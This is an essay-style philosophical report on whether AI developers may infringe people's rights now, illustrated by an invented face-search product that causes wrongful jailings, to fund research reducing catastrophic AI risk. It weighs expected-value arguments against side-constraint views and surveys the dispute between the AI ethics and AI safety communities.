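# Whether AI developers may violate people's rights now to reduce the expected risk of catastrophe

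## The trade in question and the ideas needed to judge it

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell products that harm people today. Some developers also say that the money or influence they gain from their products helps them lower the risk of a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI. Whether a developer may harm people now to lower that risk depends largely on how we settle an older dispute over whether rights limit what anyone may do to achieve a good result or are one consideration among others.

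In an invented case, a company builds a face-search product and sells it to police forces. The product compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces and returns the most likely matches. Based on the product's error rate, the company expects police to jail ten innocent people a year because of false matches. It spends the profits on research into keeping advanced AI under human control, and it believes that this research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The company is both the developer and the vendor, and the police are the users. In real cases, police have arrested innocent people after false face matches.

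### The sum

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If we measure value in lives, count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and call the chance of extinction without the research *p*, the expected loss without the research is *p* × 8 billion lives. The research lowers the chance to *p* − 0.000001, which cuts the expected loss by 0.000001 × 8 billion, or 8,000 lives, whatever *p* is. Over twenty years of sales, police jail about two hundred innocent people.

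Comparing those figures requires deciding how many wrongful jailings are as bad as one death, but with 8,000 expected deaths on one side, the exact rate hardly matters. The company's estimate of how much the research lowers the risk matters a great deal. If the reduction is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the expected gain is only eight lives, and the comparison with two hundred wrongful jailings is much closer. Nobody can tell by observation which figure is right, because the catastrophe has never happened.

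### Rights, constraints and violations

Each of the ten people has a right not to go to jail for someone else's crime, and so has a complaint that the sum leaves out. A right in this sense is a claim against another person, who owes the holder a duty. The entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts breaking such a duty with failing to give to charity. A rich person who gives nothing may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular, since no particular person can claim the gift. Someone who breaks a duty to a particular person wrongs that person, and normally owes them an apology and compensation. The holder of a right can often waive it, as an owner does when she lets a friend use her computer, but none of the ten has done so.

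The company can know that the ten hold a right without knowing how large a benefit, if any, would override it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat social aims such as greater national wealth. But some rights are trivial, such as the right to fill in a tax return in either blue or black ink.

A constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to a person, and it holds even when crossing it would produce a better outcome. One can believe in rights without believing in constraints. Robert Nozick discussed one such view, a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats violations as bad outcomes and the right choice as the one that leaves the fewest. Suppose the company's research would also stop another firm's system from putting a hundred innocent people in jail. A utilitarian about rights would count that in favour of selling, since ten violations are fewer than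 a hundred. Nozick himself held that rights are side constraints. They restrict how the company may pursue its aims, including the aim of reducing violations.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also distinguished infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating it, which is doing so without sufficient justification. A starving man may eat a pie that its owner has left to cool on a window sill, but he should apologise and pay for it if he can. Thomson takes that debt as a sign that he infringed the owner's right. Philosophers called specificationists reply that the right always contained an exception for starvation, so the man did not act against any right. Thomson and Joel Feinberg object that nobody could list all the exceptions. They add that such a right explains nothing, because one would have to settle who should win the dispute before one could say what the right was.

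Thomson defines a violation of a right as unjustified, so in her usage nobody may violate one. People dispute whether the safety research could justify what happens to the ten, which would make it only an infringement. Even then, the company would owe them something, and it would need a further argument to claim that its research excuses it from paying them.

### Doing and allowing

Doing harm means causing it, and allowing harm means failing to prevent it. If the face-search company goes on selling, it helps cause ten wrongful jailings a year. If it stops, the research stops too, and the company fails to prevent whatever danger the research would have removed. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and on their view the company cannot decide just by comparing the total harm under each option.

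The line between doing and allowing harm is less clear than the words suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Philippa Foot drew it by looking at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing a barrier to it or declining to stop it. The face-search company is hard to place because police officers make the arrests. The company is an enabler, meaning that it supplies what another agent then uses to do harm. Philosophers disagree about whether an enabler shares in doing the harm.

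The company's intentions and the uncertainty of each false arrest do not settle the matter, although people often confuse them with it. The company does not want anyone in jail, but a driver who fatally hits a pedestrian by accident has still killed her. No single false arrest is certain in advance, but a poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim who dies of it. Intention and probability may each affect what the company is permitted to do, but for separate reasons.

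Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who means to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels saw no moral difference, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts may be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. Police, for instance, need less reason than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, but a police break-in without good reason is no better than a neighbour's. Quinn's answer fits the face-search case, where the company offers a justification and the dispute is over whether it is strong enough.

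### Three forms of the trade

Trading present harm for future safety can mean three things. A harmful product can pay for safety work, as in the face-search case. The safety work can itself use something that belongs to other people. For example, a developer might, without asking, copy private messages to train a system that detects dangerous requests. Or people whom AI has already harmed can go without a remedy because researchers, funders or governments put their effort into future risk.

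That last complaint is common. Roytburg and Miller call it the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Critics say focusing on unlikely but enormous disasters draws talent, money and attention away from harms happening now, mostly to marginalised communities. On this view, the result is "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

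A funder that chooses not to help the wrongly jailed may have its priorities wrong, and may even owe them help, but it is allowing a harm that others did. The cases discussed here, the harmful product and the taken data, raise the different question of whether a developer may infringe rights for the sake of safety, because in both the developer acts on someone. Neglect is relevant here only where the developer contributed to the original harm. If the face-search company refused to compensate the ten to keep more money for research, it could not describe itself as a bystander with other priorities.

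### Present harms and future catastrophe as rival causes

The complaint about neglect has a history that affects how each side interprets the other. Researchers on present harms such as bias and loss of privacy usually call their field AI ethics, while researchers on catastrophic risk usually call theirs AI safety. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the safety camp to a mailing list of technological optimists in the mid-1990s. The camp later drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement's largest funder made AI risk an official focus in 2016. (The same funder supports the journalism centre where Justen works.) The ethics camp formed in the mid-2010s around research on fairness, including findings of racial bias in face recognition.

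The quarrel became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected to the letter, describing the harms of AI as "real and present" and tracing them to the people and companies that deploy it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say this exchange brought the tension between the two communities to wider notice. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined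 more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

It is not clear that AI ethics and AI safety compete. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writing mostly from the safety side, found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström also cites two early studies. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew in the months after the 2023 letters. The other, an experiment, found that people who were first shown AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive, and the growth in 2023 had many possible causes because interest in AI was rising generally that year. But if attention to one field increases support for the other, the trade between remedying present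 harms and reducing future risk may be smaller than its critics fear. That would not help the face-search company's case, because its false matches put people in jail regardless of how much support AI ethics research receives.

The two groups mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences by keyword and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within one group. By the same method, however, about half of the authors in that network had written on themes from both. The public argument is also no longer just between two sides. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

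Some philosophers reject the split altogether. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this Safety Conception with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue partly that the two kinds of harm often have the same cause. For example, the text in a language model's training data leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs. They also argue that the field will do better if it ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent than if it excludes whole classes of harm in advance. Work on catastrophe would then get priority only if it would prevent more harm than other work.

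On the Safety Conception, the ten wrongful jailings a year in the face-search case are themselves a safety failure, so the company cannot describe its choice as putting safety ahead of a lesser concern. It is accepting one harm from AI to reduce the chance of another. The definition does not settle whether the company may do this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that much of the work on power, legitimacy and justice for people harmed by AI falls outside AI safety because it does not mainly aim to reduce harm. That work would include the question of whether the company wrongs the ten people jailed.

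### Four positions

People who have thought about trades like this one hold four main positions:

- Some weigh the jailings as a cost like any other, and hold that the company may sell if doing so has a higher expected value than its alternatives.
- Absolutists, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, hold that constraints have absolute force, so that no expected gain in safety can buy them out.
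- Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint binds up to a certain point, and gives way once the harm that crossing it would prevent is large enough.
- Some developers and their supporters hold that a careful company has to build and sell AI at the frontier of the technology, because only there can it do the necessary research, press its rivals into better standards and warn governments in time.

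## The case for weighing rights violations by expected value

People who weigh the wrongful jailings in the face-search case like any other harm start with those who would be worse off if the company stopped selling. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone in fifteen years, most of its victims are alive now, and their deaths will be as real as this year's jailings. Nobody can identify the people whom the company's research would save, but their lives are not worth less for that reason. If the company stops selling and the research stops too, ten fewer people are wrongly jailed each year, but more people die in expectation.

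Societies already weigh rights violations against the harm they expect to prevent. Every criminal court system convicts some innocent people. A government could end wrongful convictions by closing its courts, but hardly anyone asks it to, because far more people would suffer without them.

The company weighed 8,000 expected lives saved against two hundred wrongful jailings over twenty years. Even if we count each jailing as equal to a death, which is more weight than most people would give it, the expected benefit is forty times the harm. The two would be equal only if the research lowered the risk by one in forty million.

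That is not enough to permit the sale, because an expected-value reasoner must choose the best available option, and the company has more than two. If it could keep most of its profit while selling only to police forces that require other evidence before an arrest, selling on the current terms is wrong by the company's own standard.

### What a billion dollars buys

Some philosophers have estimated how much it costs to reduce AI risk. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, puts the reduction in extinction risk from $1 billion of AI safety spending at 1 in 100,000 or more. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, this assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years and that the money removes 1% of that chance. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by the 8 billion people alive today gives 80,000 present lives saved in expectation,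 at $12,500 each.

Both assumptions come from *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), where Greaves and MacAskill meant them to be cautious. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%. Using 5% instead of 0.1% lowers the cost to $250 per life.

If the effect is proportional to spending, the face-search company's one-in-a-million reduction in risk would cost $100 million at Kosonen's rate. A company that spends much less has to explain why its research reduces risk by so much more per dollar.

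$12,500 is very cheap by the standards of public policy. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). In most of the scenarios Jones models, a country could justify spending at least 1% of its national income each year on reducing AI risk, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

However, safety research is an expensive way to save lives by the standards of charity. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the $100 million that would save 8,000 expected lives through safety research would save 25,000 through bednets. A company that jails innocent people to save expected lives should therefore give its profits to malaria prevention, unless it thinks that the risk from AI is well above 0.1%, that its research is unusually effective,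 or that future generations count too.

### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future lives. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild and a long history might follow.

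Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ future people, which assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species. A millionth of that is 100 million lives. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for some chance that people settle other planets or that computers host conscious minds. A millionth of that is 10¹⁸ lives, and the calculation would then favour the company even if its product put everyone now alive in jail.

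Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument implies humanity should reduce the risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They say democratic governments cannot base policy on it, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Greaves and MacAskill do not use their numbers to defend harming people. They limit their conclusion about what we ought to do to choices with "no serious side-constraints", and they allow that torture, for example, may be wrong whatever the stakes. Their main comparison is between ways of spending money that do no net harm in the near future. The face-search company's case depends on the further claim that the same numbers justify jailing people, and anyone who thinks rights violations should be weighed like any other harm has to defend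 that claim separately.

### Counting violations as bad outcomes

A wrongful jailing is an injustice as well as a misfortune, and a calculation that counts only suffering leaves out the injustice. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can include the injustice, as in the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick discussed. The economist Amartya Sen defended a broader view, on which the fulfilment of rights is one of the things that make an outcome good. Even with injustice included, the company's calculation would favor not selling only if each of the ten jailings counted as worse than forty deaths.

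The deaths that the company's research might prevent may be rights violations too. If a reckless developer builds a system that kills everyone, the developer violates every victim's rights, so the research prevents 8,000 violations in expectation. An asteroid that killed the same people would violate nobody's rights, so a view that counted only violations would give no reason to deflect it. Worse, such a view would imply that extinction is desirable, because extinction ends rights violations for good. Its defenders therefore have to count lives and welfare as well, which makes the large expected death tolls relevant again.

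### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If 10²⁴ future people are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by two parts in 10²² is worth 200 lives. Almost any company could claim an effect that small. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it requires any sacrifice, however large and certain, for a small enough chance of a large enough benefit. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can always raise the offer until paying has the higher expected value.

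One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but it is difficult to decide where to set the threshold. The Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a man of 56 dies on a given day, and the Marquis de Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton puts it near 1 in 2 quadrillion. The company's one-in-a-million probability would be treated as zero under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but not under Monton's.

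Kosonen argues that discounting tiny probabilities does not defeat the case for reducing extinction risk. The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is too high to ignore on any reasonable threshold, but the chance that one donor or company makes the difference may be tiny. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this second point the strongest of the three discounting arguments she considers, and answers it with an example. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing together would almost certainly have stopped it. So each operator should consider what the whole group can achieve.

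A commenter on the *Summary* asks why a utilitarian should care about the group's chances when she controls only her own choice. Kosonen's answer implies that if the company counts the combined effect of everyone's safety research, it should also count the combined harm of all the products that pay for that research.

Rejecting fanaticism also raises problems. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may require giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. It may permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

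Greaves and MacAskill add that people already act on small chances. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls drivers fanatics for wearing a seat belt. A critic replies in the 2025 essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* that wearing a seat belt is almost no burden, and that drivers adopt the habit for a lifetime of driving, over which the risk is nearer 1 in 100. The critic grants that 1 in 100,000, the figure for the billion-dollar programme, is too large to ignore. The seat belt is an even worse comparison for the face-search company, which puts the burden on other people.

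The fanaticism objection has much less force against an expected-value calculation that counts only people alive now. At most 8 billion lives are at stake, so reducing the probability of catastrophe by less than one in 8 billion saves less than one life in expectation, however many people might live in the future.

### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) accepts expected value for the sake of argument but disputes how much value the future holds. Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected value of the future is only 4*v*, the value of four centuries.

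If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of later ones, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Removing this century's risk (*f* = 1) therefore gains the value of one century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

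Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes three errors that inflate the usual estimates:

- Some authors use the total risk over all future time, which nobody alive controls. Nick Bostrom valued a cut of one in 100 million in that total at 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must fall below about two in a million.
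- Some ignore the other dangers that remain. One model priced protection against pandemics at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, limits the benefit to this century's risk, and gets $35,000 to $100,000.
- Some assume that the population will stay as large as the planet can support. If birth rates settle where some demographers expect, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born.

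The table applies the company's one in a million to each estimate of the number of lives at stake.

| Lives counted | Number at stake | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future births if birth rates stay low (Thorstad) | up to 30 billion | up to 30,000 |
| Ten billion lives a century, 20% risk each century (Thorstad's simple model) | 50 billion | 50,000 |
| Restricted estimate (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 100 million |
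| Main estimate (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ |

Thorstad's corrections reduce the value of safety research to roughly that of bednets, which would save 25,000 lives for the same $100 million. They do much less to weaken the expected-value case for jailing the ten people, because even the smallest gain in the table far outweighs the harm of two hundred jailings.

Defenders of the larger numbers reply that the risk may not stay constant. Under the time of perils hypothesis, it is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which criticizes Thorstad, adds that advanced AI may be a danger we pass through once, unlike asteroids, which threaten every century. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, answers that the hypothesis can matter even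 if it is probably false. A 1% chance that 10²⁴ people will live adds 10²² to the expected number, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases, unless some equally likely disaster cancels it.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, responds that assigning a claim even a 1% probability requires justification. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. The time of perils hypothesis combines the strong claims that risk is very high now, that it will soon fall ten-thousandfold or more, and that it will stay low for perhaps a billion years. Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols. Chappell is right that an improbable hypothesis can still dominate an expected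 value calculation, but neither side has data that would settle how improbable this one is.

### What could support one in a million

The company's figure has the same weakness. To reach one in a million, the company must multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by the share of that chance that its research removes. If the chance is 0.1%, the research has to remove a thousandth of it, and if the chance is 5%, one part in 50,000. Surveys provide expert opinion on the chance of catastrophe. For the share that research removes, Greaves and MacAskill offer their own estimate and say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Asteroid defence is easier to assess, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit Earth and can count the ones they have tracked.

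The company could still gather some evidence. It could test whether its methods reduce dangerous behaviour in today's systems, and see whether the leading developers adopt them. It could ask whether someone else would have done the same work a year later, in which case it can claim credit only for that year. It could also get estimates from people who do not share in its profits. This evidence could show that the research is useless, or that it is better than a rival project. But the company could hardly use it to distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred million, and the break-even point of one in forty million lies between them.

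Given this uncertainty, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that existing methods for studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and may increase harm. One problem they list is how to account for the dangers of exceptional actions to prevent a catastrophe.

### Firm rules on consequentialist grounds

A company that profits from a product has a motive to overrate the research that the product funds, and nobody can show that its estimate is wrong. Selection makes this worse, because if ten firms consider the same trade, the ones with the highest estimates will tend to go ahead, and those estimates are the most likely to be too high. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a parallel in medieval Europe, where people who wanted to do the most good for the distant future might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence.

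Some consequentialists conclude that the company should not make this calculation. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that people who lack time, information and impartiality usually do more good by keeping to firm principles than by calculating case by case. Rule consequentialists go further and define a wrong act as one that breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule against selling products that one expects to put innocent people in jail would prevent some useful research. But if the rule made an exception for sellers who believe their research outweighs the harm, every firm with a safety team could claim the exception, including those that are badly mistaken.

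Critics object that it makes no sense for a consequentialist to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. Hare answers that people can rarely know that it would. The rule consequentialist Brad Hooker allows exceptions to prevent disaster, which brings his view close to threshold deontology. But an AI developer will say that it is preventing disaster, so someone else needs to judge whether the exception applies.

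On this view, the ten have firm protection only because companies are bad at estimating the value of their own research. If outside auditors could measure that value reliably and confirmed the figure of 8,000 lives, a consequentialist would have no reason left to keep the rule.

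## The case for rights as limits that expected benefits cannot buy out

If outside auditors confirmed the figure of 8,000 lives, someone who believes in side constraints would not change their view on whether the face-search company may sell. The innocent people whom police will jail have a right to their freedom, and that right does not depend on how much good the profits do.

Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, explains how Nozick's side constraints work. Other people's rights rule out any act that would infringe them. An agent may use expected value to rank the remaining acts, but not to justify one that those rights rule out.

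### Why people might have such rights

Nozick's main argument for such limits is that people lead separate lives. A patient who lets a dentist drill a tooth accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person bears the loss and gets the gain. When police jail an innocent man and the company spends its profit on research, he bears the loss and almost all of the gain goes to other people. Society is not a person who experiences both, so it cannot accept a small harm for a large benefit as the patient does.

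However, the 8,000 are separate people too, each with one life. Their survival does not make up for what happens to the jailed man, because he is a different person, but that does not explain why his claim should defeat theirs.

Warren Quinn argued that a person should have the main say over what others do to his body and mind because they are parts of him. If anyone could injure him whenever that was best for everyone, he would be only "a cell in the collective whole". Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, compares the body to a car. If other people may drive my car or take it apart whenever they need to, it is really a shared car. If they may use my body whenever that produces the best result, my body does not belong to me.

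Woollard points out that Quinn's argument shows that a person's body needs some protection, but not why that protection should be against doing harm in particular. Woollard answers this with two cases in which a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it only by leaving his car in its path and missing his treatment. Bob's push in the first case intrudes on Victor's body, and a duty to block the boulder in the second would intrude on Bob's car and life for Victor's sake. A strict rule against doing harm, combined with a weaker rule against allowing it, protects what belongs to each of them.

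Jail takes away most of a person's control over his own body, so the ten have the same complaint Victor has when Bob pushes the boulder. If the company stops selling, the 8,000 are more like Victor when the boulder is already rolling, provided the company did not help create the danger. But Woollard allows that a thing can belong to someone even if others may take it in certain situations. The argument therefore rules out a general permission to use people whenever that is for the best, but it does not rule out using them in every case.

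### The paradox of deontology

If wrongful harm is so bad, it seems strange to forbid an act that would reduce it. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. In a case that Burri discusses, a murderer has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley towards them, and you can save them only by pushing a bystander into its path. Most people think you may not push him, even though pushing him would mean one killing instead of five. The paradox also arises in the face-search case, because the company's research may stop a reckless developer from committing far worse violations than the ones the company contributes to.

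One reply draws on theories, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which each agent has a special duty not to do wrong itself, much as a parent has special duties to her own child that strangers do not share. On this view, the company is responsible for the jailings it causes, and the reckless developer is responsible for the deaths it causes.

*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) argues that this reply solves only half of the problem. It explains how a company can rationally refuse to harm ten people even when harming them would prevent greater harm by someone else, because the company's duty concerns its own conduct. But with thousands of lives at risk, it seems wrong for the company to care so much about its own record. The reply may also fail to protect the ten. On some agent-centred theories, a person who merely enables someone else's wrong does not cause it and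 so escapes the strictest prohibition. A vendor could then claim to escape it because the police made the arrests.

The other reply appeals to the victim's moral status. Frances Kamm argues that constraints express our inviolability, and that we are more inviolable when there are fewer circumstances in which others may harm us without our consent. This status depends on what others are permitted to do to us, not on what they actually do. The murderer who kills the five therefore disregards their status but does not lower it. If it were permissible to push the bystander, however, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five on the track. Forbidding the push also does not excuse the murders. Burri compares this to the case of a student who must not cheat in an exam she hasn't studied for, which does not mean she was right not to study.

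Kamm argues that this status matters even to the five, who die with it intact, because people are rational agents who want to be in charge of their own lives and value that apart from its effect on their welfare. But people are also feeling creatures who care whether they live or die, which is a reason to save as many as possible. Kamm accepts that these two considerations can conflict and that inviolability need not always take priority. Bruns defends a stronger version, which gives people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them, though this is hardest to accept when the danger is extinction.

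Michael Otsuka objects that being in charge of one's life includes being able to defend it. If people may harm bystanders to protect others, each person is easier to harm but also easier to defend. Otsuka suggests that the gain outweighs the loss when the harm prevented is sufficiently greater than the harm done, as when killing one bystander saves several people from murder. By that reasoning, jailing ten people to save thousands from a reckless developer could leave everyone with more control over their own lives. Burri agrees that people need rights to defend themselves against attackers, but denies that these rights permit harming innocent third parties. The ten are innocent third parties, so if Burri is right, Otsuka's objection does not help the company.

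### Chappell's version of the paradox

Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that constraints undermine themselves. *Preference and Prevention* (2022), a talk announcement from Nanyang Technological University, summarises his argument that people who take constraints seriously should want others to respect them, but that this preference is incompatible with caring enough about whether the victims survive.

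Suppose five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a stranger could stop them all by killing a sixth person. If we measure how bad an outcome is in ordinary murders, five murders score 5. If we should prefer that the stranger respect the constraint against killing, then killing one to save five must score more than 5. If the stranger kills the sixth person but the five die anyway, the outcome scores at most 6, because the stranger meant well and so it is no worse than six ordinary murders. Once the sixth person is dead, then, saving the other five improves the outcome by less than one murder, although it ought to matter far more than that.

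Deontologists can avoid Chappell's argument by denying that onlookers should want the constraint respected. Chappell's later essay, *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, calls this the "quiet" view, on which I must not kill one person to save five but may hope that someone else does. The "robust" view is that everyone should want the constraint respected. According to the essay, almost every deontologist who commented on Chappell's paper took the quiet view, and one journal rejected the paper on the grounds that this view was obviously standard.

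The agent-centred reply fits the quiet view easily, because one agent's duty need not give anyone else a reason to support it. Kamm's reply fits less well, because if the bystander's status makes it wrong for anyone to kill him, it is odd for onlookers to hope that someone will. A defender of Kamm can say that status concerns what people may do, while hope concerns what happens, but then it is harder to explain why the status is so important. Defenders of either reply can accept Chappell's argument, but only if they give up the claim that we should want other people to respect constraints.

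On the quiet view, the face-search company is still forbidden to sell. But if the sale would save 8,000 lives, the constraint gives an outsider no reason to stop it. The ten people could object on their own behalf, since Chappell's argument is about people with no personal stake. A government could object too, because its police make the arrests. Other outsiders would have to rely on the consequentialist argument that firm rules are needed because companies are bad at estimating the value of their own research.

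### How critics of catastrophic-risk arguments use rights

Public critics usually want other people to respect rights, so they need either the robust view or a practical argument of that kind. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) offer both sorts of argument. They say that cost-benefit analysis cannot accommodate principles such as human rights, which protect dignity and autonomy. They also deny that the moral worth of persons, in Kant's sense, is a quantity that can grow large enough to outweigh present duties. They favour approaches on which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. In a note, they add that this holds at least if rights are side constraints, citing Nozick. They do not argue that rights are side constraints, so their conclusion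 depends on arguments like Quinn's and Kamm's.

Most of the paper is about evidence and attention. Loi and colleagues object that estimates of AI risk come from polling experts about events without precedent, and that companies can use safety research to look responsible while avoiding accountability for present harms. They also describe a path in which human rights violations weaken democracies, coordination fails, and societies become unable to deal with existential threats. They claim that longtermists neglect such paths, but grant that this claim needs more research. If violations do raise the risk of catastrophe in this way, a consequentialist should count that against the face-search company. But adding this risk to the company's calculation does not show that the calculation is the wrong way to decide.

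The figure of 8,000 counts only people alive now, so their complaint that longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous future populations does not apply to it. Their claim about rights still applies, whichever population the company counts.

In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues warn that longtermism can justify "sacrificing present people's rights and interests" to prevent a prophesied extinction. They see this as a general danger of maximising theories. They also draw on some African ethical thought to base constraints on membership in a community rather than on a person's authority over his own body. On this view, each member has a superlative value through belonging to the community, so imposing a sacrifice on one to help many may be wrong. The same tradition allows some partiality towards people alive today.

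Jecker and colleagues add that people who never come to exist are not wronged by never existing. If they are right, future generations have no rights to set against those of the ten. But people alive now who would die in a catastrophe do have such rights, so the strongest part of the company's case remains.

Their other objections do not depend on rights. They say that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about ethics, that forecasts of existential risk from AI cannot draw on empirical evidence, and that talk of extinction diverts attention from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. They conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other problems. They do not claim that infringing a right is always wrong, however large the gain in safety.

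### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the claim about distraction, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

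The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. The best evidence that the headlines distracted readers from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

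This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms, but we can infer little from it about grants or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. For a believer in side constraints, public attention does not affect what the company may do to the ten, who have the same right whether people are thinking about wrongful arrests or extinction.

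### What the company may and may not do

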